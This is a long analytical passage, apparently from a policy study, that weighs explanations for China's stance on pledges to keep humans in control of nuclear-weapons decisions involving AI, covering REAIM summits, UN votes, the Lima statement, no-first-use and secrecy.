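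In that initiative, China supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The objection to exclusive groups is mainly a complaint about access to technology, and is hard to apply to a summit that nearly 100 countries attended. But Chinese officials connect safety with access. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

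Jiang (2026) writes that Beijing blames worsening security threats on "the unilateralism of specific countries" rather than on the new technologies themselves. This view would give Beijing a reason to resist rules drafted by those countries or their allies.

Xi has been trying to create a forum of China's own. On 1 November 2025, the day after the First Committee voted on Mexico's draft, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation could set governance rules. Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai, Dawn reported, while the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). As reported, neither project covers nuclear weapons, so they are evidence of how China prefers to make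 rules, but not of what it would accept on nuclear weapons.

Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, comes closest to making the authorship argument about military AI. Yuan, a specialist on Chinese security policy at the University of Sydney, notes that Beijing promotes arms control discussions in multilateral frameworks and favours agreements against using AI-enabled weapons to attack other countries' strategic assets. But it declines to be bound by declarations from forums such as REAIM. Yuan calls China's overall position ambivalent, and also cites analysts who think it simply wants flexibility.

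Yuan quotes a statement China made to the First Committee on 23 October 2025, which calls for an "open, just and effective security governance mechanism" for military AI. China made the statement in the debate on conventional weapons, eight days before the committee voted on AI in nuclear command.

### The same sponsors at the UN and at REAIM

If the authorship argument is right, China should be more willing to support texts at the UN, where it can bargain over the wording as a full member. Its record on military AI in general supports this, since China appears to have voted for resolution 80/58 but declined the REAIM text in A Coruña two months later.

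The Netherlands and South Korea, both US allies, had sponsored the resolution and founded REAIM, so their nationality can hardly explain the difference, but the venue might. This differs slightly from Herman's argument, since it suggests that China can accept a Western draft that has gone through the UN. The comparison is imperfect because Spain hosted the 2026 summit and the two texts differed in content.

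Some observers think the UN has become a parallel platform that draws governments away from REAIM. RSIS considers this misleading, because the sponsors of the UN resolutions, the Netherlands and South Korea, meant them to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. But China could still treat the UN as a substitute for REAIM, whatever the sponsors intended.

China has also affirmed human control in general terms at UN meetings. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control and that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation, The Straits Times reported. As reported, he did not mention nuclear weapons.

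China's abstention on Resolution 80/23 is harder to reconcile with this view. Mexico drafted the resolution and the United States opposed it, so if China mainly objected to American authorship and wanted the subject handled at the UN, this was about as good an opportunity to vote in favor as it was likely to get.

A defender of the authorship argument could reply that China wants to be a co-author, and that it did not write the Mexican draft. That may be true, but it makes the argument very hard to disprove, because almost any text that China declines will be one it did not write. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the UN setting may help explain why China abstained while the rest of the P5 voted no.

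### The Hague endorsement

The best objection to the authorship argument is that China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, at a summit hosted by a NATO member. If a Western host or a draft by US allies were enough to make China decline, it would have declined then too. Fox News reported that China's reasons for declining the Blueprint were unclear.

One reply is that the first text, which DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* calls "modest", was much less demanding than the Blueprint. But this reply undermines much of the argument, because it means that China considered what the text said as well as who wrote it.

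A better argument for this view is the timing of China's own initiative. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative eight months after the summit in The Hague and eleven months before the one in Seoul. China may have been less willing to endorse another global framework once it had its own to promote. Mao's answer in 2024 is consistent with this, although she did not give it as the reason. But China endorsed the text in The Hague even though it already had its own 2021 position paper on military AI.

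Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* presents the summit as a contest between the two powers, which would make an endorsement look like taking Washington's side. But many other governments also declined, presumably often for reasons unrelated to whether China had written the text, and China may have shared some of those reasons.

Besides his point about authorship, Herman said that China sees multilateral efforts of this kind as attempts to limit its use of AI for military advantage. That objection is to the substance of such efforts, so it would apply equally to a UN resolution with the same content.

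### Saving the promise for Washington

The bargaining argument starts from the fact that the US government publicly sought this pledge. Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* quotes Tarun Chhabra, then a technology official at the National Security Council, as saying that autonomous systems should not get near a launch decision and that "all countries around the world should sign up to that". According to GZERO Media, the White House had also disclosed before the Seoul summit that China refused to make such a commitment.

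It is less clear when China refused. The Pacific Research Institute article, an opinion piece, says that Biden raised the matter with Xi in California in November 2023 and that Beijing rejected the US initiative at talks in Geneva. But Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the two governments' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. Either way, Xi agreed with Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, must make decisions on nuclear weapons, which US officials had not been able to get China to do by September.

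On the bargaining argument, China acted as a sensible negotiator would. If it had endorsed the Blueprint alongside some 60 other governments, it would have given Washington the statement it wanted, and most of the credit would have gone to the hosts. By affirming human control in a meeting with Biden, Xi made the statement a result of the relationship between the two countries.

China has treated nuclear talks as part of that wider relationship before. In July 2024 its Foreign Ministry suspended arms control talks with the United States because of US arms sales to Taiwan. By the same reasoning, it could offer a nuclear pledge to improve relations. In Lima, after Trump's election, Xi told Biden that China still wanted a "stable, healthy and sustainable" relationship and was ready to work with the new administration.

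Chinese officials put unusual weight on meetings between the two presidents. In September 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the pattern of exchanges between Xi and Trump had become "the most valuable strategic asset in China-U.S. relations" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Human control is also a convenient subject for such meetings because China could offer something on nuclear risk without discussing the size of its arsenal. Perry World House (2026) suggests that governments may have more room to agree on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear or AI matters.

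This version predicts that China will agree in meetings with US presidents and hold back elsewhere. The Lima meeting fits that prediction, but it fits the authorship argument almost as well, since China wrote its own summary. The meetings between Xi and Trump are a better test.

### The September 2026 agreement

Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They settled more details during Xi's state visit to the United States on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a China–US dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents involving AI. Separately from the eight outcomes, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis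 communication as soon as possible.

The governments again published their own versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own term. A group declaration would have required the governments to agree on one term.

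Much about this agreement fits the bargaining argument. Mint describes the AI understanding as part of a wider attempt to stabilise relations, and the same visit produced a tariff arrangement covering $30 billion of goods. Earlier in the year, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, had noted that the two sides' trade negotiators were now mainly responsible for coordinating AI issues. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had sought the AI talks because it feared falling behind. If Chinese leaders believe this, they will think they have something the United States wants.

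But the eight outcomes include no pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, which would have supported the bargaining argument most directly. The only outcome about nuclear weapons concerns Iran. At the White House, Xi did call on both countries to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but that statement is about AI in general.

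The two presidents could have repeated the Lima sentence or used a proposal that Jiang had published shortly before the visit. He suggested an explicit rule that AI must not decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. Jiang takes part in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. By the time of the visit, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

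The reason may lie on the American side. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said after the talks that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up American AI work to China because the United States was ahead. The Biden administration had pressed for a nuclear pledge for months. If Trump did not ask for one, China had little reason to offer it. The Fudan analysis had also predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade matters such as export controls, leaving less room for nuclear command.

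Between November 2024 and November 2026, Xi met Biden once, in Lima, and Trump four times, the last in Shenzhen. Only the Lima meeting is known to have produced a published affirmation of human control over nuclear weapons. Bessent's account of Xi and Trump's conversation in Shenzhen may describe another affirmation, but the two governments have not put it in a joint text.

### A sale without a price

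The bargaining argument also assumes that China got something in return for its pledge at Lima, and it's hard to identify what that was. The passage on AI in the White House summary records no US concession. Biden had two months left in office, so China had little reason to expect lasting favours from him. Xi may have meant the pledge as a gesture towards the next administration, or as a show of goodwill that required little of China. Either would be consistent with a wish to steady relations without being much of a bargain.

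A simpler explanation for why the pledge would come from Xi in person is that officials may be unable to commit China without his approval. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, writing about crisis hotlines, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response. Her point applies at least as strongly to nuclear weapons. US negotiators would then hear nothing new until the presidents meet, whether or not anyone in Beijing is holding out for a better offer.

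Freeman's point explains Lima better than it explains the Blueprint. Governments can endorse a REAIM text after the summit ends, as ten did after A Coruña, so Xi could have approved the Blueprint later.

### What China could say alone

Any preference China has about forums should matter least when it speaks for itself, because it can state that humans will always decide on the use of its nuclear weapons without a co-author, host or vote. Its April 2026 report to the NPT parties came close, but it only repeated what the two presidents had affirmed in Lima and made no explicit promise about China's own forces.

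The authorship argument does not explain this gap, since China would be the only author. The bargaining argument explains it better. After Lima, China gained little by withholding the narrow wording, so it gave up almost nothing by repeating it to the other NPT parties. Washington would still value a promise about China's own forces, or one that covered warning and advice as well as the final decision. If China is saving such a promise, one would expect China to offer it to a US president eventually, but there is no public sign that it had done so by November 2026.

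China could also have proposed a joint statement on AI while it chaired the P5 process, but none of its published accounts from that period mentions one.

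## The view that China puts no-first-use ahead of pledges about AI

In 2024 China asked the other four nuclear-weapon states for a treaty, or at least a joint statement, in which the five would promise never to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The proposal did not concern AI, and none of the four agreed to it. China's reluctance over AI texts may follow from the same priorities. On this view, nuclear danger comes from first-use policies, missile defence and very large arsenals, so a pledge about AI deals with a side issue and lets the largest nuclear powers look responsible without giving anything up. Chinese officials often make the general argument in nuclear forums. But they are not known to have used it to explain why China stayed out of a human-control statement, and Xi affirmed human control in Lima without getting a no-first-use pledge in return.

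### What Chinese officials blame

In *Statement on Nuclear Disarmament*, a speech to the NPT parties, the head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry gave a full version of the argument (Sun, 2025). Sun criticised the United States for keeping a first-use policy, planning to spend $1.7 trillion on its nuclear forces, stationing weapons abroad and developing the Golden Dome missile defence system. He called these "the issues that really need to be addressed" in the treaty's review. He said governments could discuss risk reduction and transparency, but those subjects "cannot become the core of the current review cycle". Sun did not mention AI, but a human-control pledge is a risk-reduction measure, so his ranking would put it low on the agenda.

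Jiang explained the reasoning in an April 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network. He wrote that China believes governments must address root causes as well as symptoms, and that the root causes are some nuclear powers' readiness to contemplate nuclear war and their pursuit of superiority. Risk-reduction measures are therefore "not a panacea". In a text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), China uses harsher language, opposing the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks.

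Missile defence matters in this argument because China has far fewer warheads than the United States. China's force deters an attack only if some of its missiles would survive a first strike and reach their targets. Interceptors that could not stop a full Chinese salvo might still stop the few missiles left after such a strike. In April 2026 China proposed 25 points for the NPT review conference's final document in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026). In one of them, China calls offensive and defensive forces inseparable and urges "the relevant country" to stop building defences that damage strategic stability.

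Chinese officials also argue that the countries with the largest arsenals bear the first responsibility for disarmament. Sun told the NPT parties that two countries hold 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons and should make deep cuts before others do. A year earlier, Sun (2024), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo*, had called it "unfair and unreasonable" to ask countries with very different forces and policies to accept the same disarmament obligations. At the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, ambassador Shen Jian asked for a "fair, reasonable, rational, and pragmatic approach to nuclear disarmament", according to TASS's *China backs balanced control over nuclear weapons*. TG&VN's Vietnamese-language *Trung Quốc kêu gọi cộng đồng quốc tế chung tay giảm thiểu* reported that his colleague Li Chijiang told the First Committee in October 2026 that nuclear-armed states should abandon policies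 of first use and that the country with the largest arsenal should make real cuts.

This argument is reasonable for warhead numbers but doesn't apply well to human control. A state with 600 warheads gives up no more than one with 5,000 when it promises that a person will decide whether to use them. The 2026 working paper's statement that no risk-reduction measure is "universally applicable" is more relevant, but China's main proposal in the same paper is a single rule for all five nuclear-weapon states.

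### The proposed treaty

China has pledged no-first-use since its first nuclear test in October 1964, and in 1994 it gave the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft no-first-use treaty. It revived the idea at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2024 and repeated it at the Security Council on 18 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The United States made its public appeal on AI and nuclear weapons in May, so that appeal can't have prompted China to revive the proposal.

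China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the terms in *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), a July 2024 paper for the NPT parties. Under the central article, each party would undertake not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against another party "at any time and under any circumstances". The parties would also support a separate treaty protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack or threats of it. The no-first-use treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, though a party could leave if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. China offered to discuss the proposal within the P5 and said it would accept a political statement instead of a treaty.

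The draft elements do not cover inspections, alert levels or the types of weapon a party may keep. Jiang reports that China's disarmament ambassador was willing to discuss definitions and verification, but it is hard to see what inspectors could verify, since a missile built for retaliation can usually be fired first as well. The draft also leaves out the four nuclear-armed states outside the P5, so India and Pakistan could continue to threaten each other.

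### How the other four replied

The first US reaction was fairly open. In April 2024 Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, said she would love to ask China about the idea, which The Diplomat's *Is the US Finally Taking China's NFU Seriously?* (2024) took as a sign that Washington might consider it. In May Bonnie Jenkins told senators that US agencies would have to review the proposal together, and asked how no-first-use fitted with China's nuclear build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. She also complained that China had declined a second meeting on risk reduction and had not given substantive answers to US suggestions, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *US questions China's no-first-use nuclear call given buildup* (2024). In August, after China had suspended the bilateral talks, a State Department official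 called the proposal a likely attempt to "deflect responsibility" for that refusal, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

Russia responded politely to the idea but made no commitment. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told TASS in March 2024 that Moscow was studying it and wanted to know the West's position first, and that nobody had raised it at the P5 meeting in Riyadh. In April, Russian official Vladimir Yermakov ruled out discussing it with Washington, according to TASS's *No plans for Russia-US debate on China's non-aggression idea for nuclear powers*. In August, Ryabkov saw "grains of reason" in it (TASS's *Russia in touch with China over idea of no-first-use agreement*). But Russian doctrine allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatens the state, which the treaty would forbid if the attacker were one of the other four P5 states.

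Britain and France kept their existing policies. Britain told the NPT parties in 2025 that it would consider using nuclear weapons only "in extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of its NATO allies. This policy does not rule out using them first. French doctrine includes a single warning strike to stop an aggressor before a wider nuclear exchange.

William Alberque, a former head of NATO's arms control centre, gives the harshest assessment in a 2025 paper for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. He says all four see the proposal as a "non-starter". He argues that weaker states deter stronger neighbours partly through the threat of first use, and that a pledge would remove that protection for Taiwan and others. He also thinks China promotes no-first-use to distract from its first nuclear test in 1964, its continued testing in 1994 and the expansion of its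 arsenal since 2020. He wants China to declare its planned warhead numbers, stop producing fissile material for weapons and accept arms control talks.

Alberque's complaint closely resembles the Chinese complaint about AI pledges. Each side thinks the other is offering words that require no sacrifice to avoid the subject that matters. When the United States criticised China's build-up in the First Committee in November 2025, it also said that the obstacle to disarmament was not a shortage of "conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

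The three Western powers gave China some grounds for its version. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered jointly with Britain and the United States, restated the three countries' 2022 promise on human control while opposing Mexico's resolution. It also criticised one unnamed nuclear-weapon state for a "significant and opaque build-up" and rejected a claim that their alliance guarantees were "hastening nuclear decision-making". A Chinese diplomat could fairly say that the promise helped them present themselves as the responsible powers without changing their first-use policies.

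### How no-first-use could give leaders time

The best case for connecting no-first-use to AI is that the policy gives leaders more time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and a state that plans to launch on warning has to decide before then, so it will be tempted to rely more on software. A state that will only retaliate can wait until warheads explode, so its leaders lose nothing by doubting a false alarm.

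In his paper on emerging technologies, Jiang reports that some Chinese experts believe no-first-use would address the danger from AI at its root, because it makes nuclear command systems much less complex and relieves time pressure. If all five states adopted the policy and believed one another, their adversaries could relax too. On this view, a separate promise about human control adds little, because the policy already gives people enough time to decide.

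But having time to decide doesn't guarantee that a human will make the decision. A state could keep a no-first-use pledge with a system that fires automatically once sensors detect nuclear explosions on its territory. The enemy would have struck first, but no human would decide to fire back. A government worried that an attack would kill its leaders might want such a system. Conversely, a president who personally orders a first strike after a week of deliberation has broken no promise about human control.

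The pressure to decide within minutes comes from the fear of losing nuclear weapons before they can be fired, not from a policy of first use. A state that resorts to nuclear weapons because it is losing a conventional war could deliberate for days. Britain keeps the option of first use but has little need to launch on warning, because it relies on submarines at sea that a surprise attack would be unlikely to find.

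### A state that fears being disarmed

Jiang qualifies the argument by saying that deterrence keeps working as long as a state's ability to strike back "remains reliable". In his April 2026 commentary, he writes that China is modernising its forces because it fears other nuclear powers have eroded the credibility of that ability. If so, Chinese leaders are not sure they meet the condition that would let them wait.

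A state may still want fast warning of an attack even if it has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Missile silos are the clearest case, because they do not move, an adversary knows where they are, and missiles left in them during an attack may be destroyed before they can be launched. Mount (2024), an American analyst, notes that Washington expects China to keep large numbers of its new silo-based and submarine-based weapons ready to launch on warning of an attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, also sees growing Chinese interest in launching under attack.

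Alberque counts a launch-on-warning capability among the signs that China has moved beyond no-first-use. This is debatable, because if enemy missiles really are in flight, the enemy has used nuclear weapons first, and launching in reply arguably keeps the pledge. But if the warning is false, China would become the first user by mistake. A no-first-use state that launches on warning therefore has an unusually strong reason to want people to check the warning as well as give the order, and only the broad wording covers both.

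The same reasoning applies to missile defence. Jiang mentions experts who think AI favours the attacker so heavily that a rapid strike could paralyse all retaliation, and asks whether both sides could live with that belief. A government that believed this would feel more pressure to automate. Chinese officials could be right that US missile defence and first-use policies create much of the danger, but if that danger pushes governments to automate, it makes safeguards on AI more urgent.

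### Whether officials make the link to AI

China has had several occasions to cite no-first-use as its reason for declining a text on human control, but it did not do so in the statements reported here. After the Seoul summit, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman pointed reporters to Xi's initiative on AI governance. At A Coruña, Li Chijiang explained China's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to a Chinese official summary described in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Eight months later, Li spoke about first use to the First Committee but, as reported, did not connect it to military AI.

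China's explanation of its abstention on resolution 80/23 is better evidence. RSIS reports that it resembled the explanations of the other nuclear-weapon states. If so, no-first-use was probably not the main reason China gave, since none of the other four has such a policy.

The link between no-first-use and AI therefore comes mainly from scholars, and even they don't present it as a reason to refuse pledges about AI. Jiang recommends both reaffirming human control and holding talks on the benefits of no-first-use. India, which also has a no-first-use policy, called for both in October 2026, according to News India Times.

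The 2026 working paper supports a milder claim about China's priorities. China called no-first-use the "logical first step" for putting the P5's 2022 statement into practice. None of the paper's 25 points mentions AI or human control, although China's national report, published nine days earlier, had repeated the Lima sentence. China apparently did not consider the principle important enough to include among its requests. Other governments pushed harder on the issue. When the conference president's first draft called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times, several delegations said it did not deal adequately with AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026).

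### Lima without a no-first-use pledge

The Lima statement is the main objection to this view. China was campaigning for no-first-use at the time. It had published its draft terms in July 2024, and on 16 October, a month before Xi met Biden, its spokeswoman repeated that China was ready to negotiate. Xi then joined Biden in affirming human control in a text that did not mention no-first-use, even though the United States had just dismissed the proposal. Whatever priority China gives to no-first-use, it did not make it a condition for accepting the narrow wording.

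China has also accepted other risk-reduction measures without a no-first-use pledge. It has an agreement with Russia to notify each other of missile launches, and it told relevant countries in advance about its September 2024 test of an intercontinental missile over the Pacific.

A defender of this view could say that China gives priority to no-first-use without making it a precondition for anything else. China would accept a pledge on AI if another government proposed one, but wouldn't put much effort into promoting its own. That would help explain why China used its term as P5 chair to circulate a paper on no-first-use and published nothing on human control. It doesn't explain why China didn't add its name at the Seoul summit, where other governments had already drafted the text.

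The complaint that such pledges let the largest powers win credit too easily also poorly explains China's position in Seoul. Most of the governments that endorsed the Blueprint had no nuclear weapons from which a pledge could distract attention. In Lima, China made a joint affirmation with the United States, whose first-use policy and missile defences it blames more than any other country's. If that complaint had decided the matter, China should have found the Lima text harder to accept than the Seoul one.

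## The view that China protects its freedom of action and secrecy

The Blueprint in Seoul used the broad wording, which covers "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. In Lima two months later, Xi accepted only the narrow wording, which covers the decision itself. China may have treated the two texts differently because it avoids wording that could limit what it does. The broad wording could cover AI in early warning and decision support, where the Chinese military sees many uses for it, and any promise about nuclear command leads to questions about how China is keeping that promise. This view fits the wording of the texts well, but the evidence about Chinese systems is much thinner. Research papers and contracts show what interests the military, but not what it has put into its nuclear command. The three Western powers also want AI in nuclear command, yet they wrote the broad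 wording.

### What China might want to keep open

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), calls its long-term goal "intelligentisation", a shift from forces linked by information networks to forces that rely on AI and automation. It has set 2035 as a milestone, according to Yuan. The PLA is interested in using AI for early warning, command and decision-making in both nuclear and conventional forces.

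A military that is still modernising its command system, as China's is, does not yet know which jobs it will give to software. By endorsing the broad wording, China would promise human control of every critical step in that system. Perry World House lists the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new among the obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It adds that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so these obstacles are often smaller than people claim.

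China also has a defensive reason to want faster warning. Yuan reports a fear that AI-assisted US surveillance could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea and expose them to precise strikes. AI could also improve the defences against any missiles that survived. A planner who believes this will want to detect an attack early and give leaders a usable assessment within minutes. The word "informing" most plausibly covers this kind of work.

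Yuan finds, however, that Chinese analysts' trust in AI remains fairly low and that they stress human intervention in nuclear command. They worry about errors nobody can explain, hasty decisions, and data corrupted by an enemy. If the PLA shares this caution, the broad wording would forbid little that it plans to do soon, and China would be protecting its option to use the technology later rather than an existing programme.

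### Research, contracts and fielded systems

For the February SIPRI study *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) searched official documents, technical journals, news reports and industry sources for evidence of AI in nuclear forces. The official Chinese documents contain little evidence of it, and the 2025 white paper's remark on improving early warning and command does not mention AI.

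Most of what outsiders know about how China organises its nuclear command comes from secondary sources. Saalman uses one of these, a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute in the United States. It describes over-the-horizon radars and early-warning satellites whose data would go to joint command posts. She calls the development of these sensors "alleged" and writes that AI would "ostensibly" help the missile force sift the data, a plausible use that nobody has publicly confirmed.

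The study's summary makes stronger claims than its chapter on China. The summary says that China "has integrated" decision-making and situational awareness into radars, early-warning platforms and two types of bomber. The chapter says only that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion", and it describes the early-warning platform as one that detects cyber threats. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that AI already helps China watch for incoming missiles.

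The table sorts the study's most relevant examples by how far each had got.

| Example in Saalman | Stage | Bearing on nuclear warning or command |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Early Warning Academy uses AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders | Reported research | Close to missile warning; no sign of use in service |
| State missile company applies deep learning to recognise targets from several radars | Research since 2015 | Possible, but the study names no nuclear use |
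| EverSec platform for "early warning" | Contract reported in 2020 | Cyber threats, not missiles |
| 4Paradigm, a seller of software for decision-making and modelling | Contract with the ground forces | No nuclear role stated |
| Jilin-1 satellite identifies small objects | In orbit, with AI since 2022 | Observation of the Earth, not launch detection |
| Experimental military AI linked to the Chinese chatbots Ernie Bot and Spark | Test | Predicting how enemies behave |

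The work on hypersonic gliders comes closest to the broad wording. These weapons manoeuvre in flight, so a forecast of where one will land would directly inform a leader's decision. But a published result from a military academy does not show that a warning centre uses the method. The satellite is the only example in the table that is clearly in operation, and it has no stated role in nuclear warning. Much of the other open Chinese material on AI and nuclear technology concerns power stations.

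The Pentagon claims that China is moving towards being able to launch before incoming warheads explode, but that doesn't show that China uses AI for this either. A government preparing to respond that fast would have good reason to want AI, but the United States and the Soviet Union both prepared for launch on warning long before today's machine learning existed. Yuan, writing three months after the SIPRI study, still found public information on AI in China's nuclear forces "hard to come by".

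Saalman also sees a possible change of position in the white paper's more general wording on human control, but China has since restated the Lima sentence. She lists China among the states that did not endorse the 2023 Call to Action, but it did. Her account therefore makes China look more consistently reluctant than it was.

### Why a smaller force hides more

Secrecy helps a small nuclear force survive. If a country has 300 missile silos but only 100 missiles, an attacker who does not know which silos are full has to hit all 300 instead of 100. Mobile launchers also depend on being hard to find. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal more, because an attacker who knows the numbers still could not destroy enough of them to prevent retaliation.

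AI makes concealment more valuable because it helps an adversary search. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarises, warned that AI could be dangerous merely by making retaliation less credible, even if it did not destroy deterrence completely. The report suggested that a threatened state could attack the enemy's sensors, use its own AI to mislead them, or deceive the enemy in other ways. All of these measures work better if the enemy knows little about the forces it is looking for.

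China also has reason to keep its procedures secret, because an honest account of its safeguards could weaken them. If China published how its officers check a warning, an adversary would learn which sensors to blind and how long it would have before anyone noticed. If China described the software, an adversary might corrupt the data used to train it, a danger that Yuan discusses. Chinese officials are not known to have made this argument about human control. They have said only that a uniform standard of transparency is wrong for countries with different forces and policies.

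China's no-first-use proposal led to questions in 2024. A promise of human control could also lead to questions about which systems it covers, who checks the warnings, and what happens if the leadership cannot be reached.

Secrecy explains China's abstention on resolution 80/23 better than its absence from the Blueprint. The resolution urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control, while the Blueprint's nuclear clause asked for no report. China's experience since Lima should also have reassured it that a government can affirm human control without explaining how it works. More than a year after Xi affirmed the principle, Saalman could not tell at which stages of a nuclear decision it would apply in China.

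### The July 2026 missile test

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nuclear-powered Chinese submarine fires test missile in the Pacific* (2026), it was China's first known submarine missile test since 1982 and its first known from a nuclear-powered submarine.

Australia, New Zealand and Japan all said that China had told them about its July 6 missile test beforehand, though New Zealand heard only on the day, according to ul Khaliq and Gokce's *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (2026). Later reports that China skipped the customary notice are therefore only partly right. The dispute is about how much notice and detail China gave. The US State Department said it had received a few hours' warning without enough detail, well short of the standards of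 the other four P5 states, according to The Straits Times' *China gave little notice, detail to US before July 6 missile test*. In August a US official told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had not warned every affected country and had given the others "only two hours' notice at best". The United States and 40 other countries signed a statement in favour of advance notice, according to Mint's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026).

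China called its warning of the missile test a goodwill gesture. Its representative in Geneva, Li Chijiang, said that China does not belong to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles, and so is not bound by it (Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026)). The code is only a political commitment, even for its members. China evidently prefers to decide for itself how much notice to give, and staying out of the code gave it an answer when others complained. The same preference could make it careful about agreeing to a sentence on human control.

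But China announced the time of the launch, and state media published a photograph of the missile leaving the water, so it was not trying to hide the test. It also has a standing agreement with Russia on launch notifications, so it accepts some such rules when it has negotiated them itself. The test is also only loosely related to AI in nuclear command. Saalman notes that China's submarine-launched missiles do not feature in its discussions of AI.

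### What Party control makes cheap

Beijing would give up almost nothing by promising that a human will decide on nuclear use, because the Communist Party already restricts that decision to very few people. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute report cited by Saalman, orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs other operations. Leaders who won't let a general launch on his own authority are unlikely to want to give a machine that power. Perry World House makes a similar point about governments in general, which have found launch by algorithm "relatively easy to disavow".

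Party control is a good reason to doubt that China wants to automate the launch decision, and it helps explain why Xi could accept the Lima sentence. It is a weaker answer to the argument about the broad wording, because it determines who may give the order but not how the leader learns that an attack is under way. A leader who distrusts his officers might even prefer a warning from software to one passed up through several of them.

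Another reason the broad wording would restrict China little is that it names no systems, provides for no inspection, and lets each government decide which actions count as "critical". China could have endorsed the Blueprint and continued all the research in the table above. If an AI warning system came to light years later, critics would cite the promise against Beijing, but China already accepts that risk with other vague commitments. For example, a critic could use the Lima sentence on prudent and responsible military AI against almost any new weapon.

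A defender of the freedom-of-action view could reply that a vague promise is most awkward for a government that intends to test the promise's limits. This is plausible, but it assumes that China has plans for AI in its nuclear command, which the public evidence does not establish.

### The same motive in Washington, London and Paris

The United States openly wants AI in its nuclear command. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of bringing machine learning into the architecture of nuclear systems. In the same passage, which Saalman quotes, he repeated the broad version of the US promise to keep a human in the loop. The US government evidently sees no conflict between that broad wording and a large role for AI.

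France and the United Kingdom take a similar position, as their joint objection with the United States to resolution 80/23 showed. Saltini's earlier study, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), drew on confidential talks among experts from all five nuclear-weapon states. She found that all five governments saw value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. They also all stressed human oversight, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. Older, rule-based programs have been part of nuclear command since the Cold War.

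China's wish to use AI in nuclear command can't alone explain its absence from the Blueprint, because the United States, the United Kingdom and France have the same wish and endorsed the text. China may also be wary of wording it didn't write. The three powers wrote the promise, so they know what they meant by "critical" and can defend their reading, whereas China would be adopting a sentence that others might interpret strictly when judging its conduct. Another possible reason is that China is less open. Saalman finds that the United States publishes far more than China about AI and nuclear forces. US generals already answer questions about the subject in Congress, so the promise brings them little new scrutiny, while China would be opening a subject on which it has said almost nothing.

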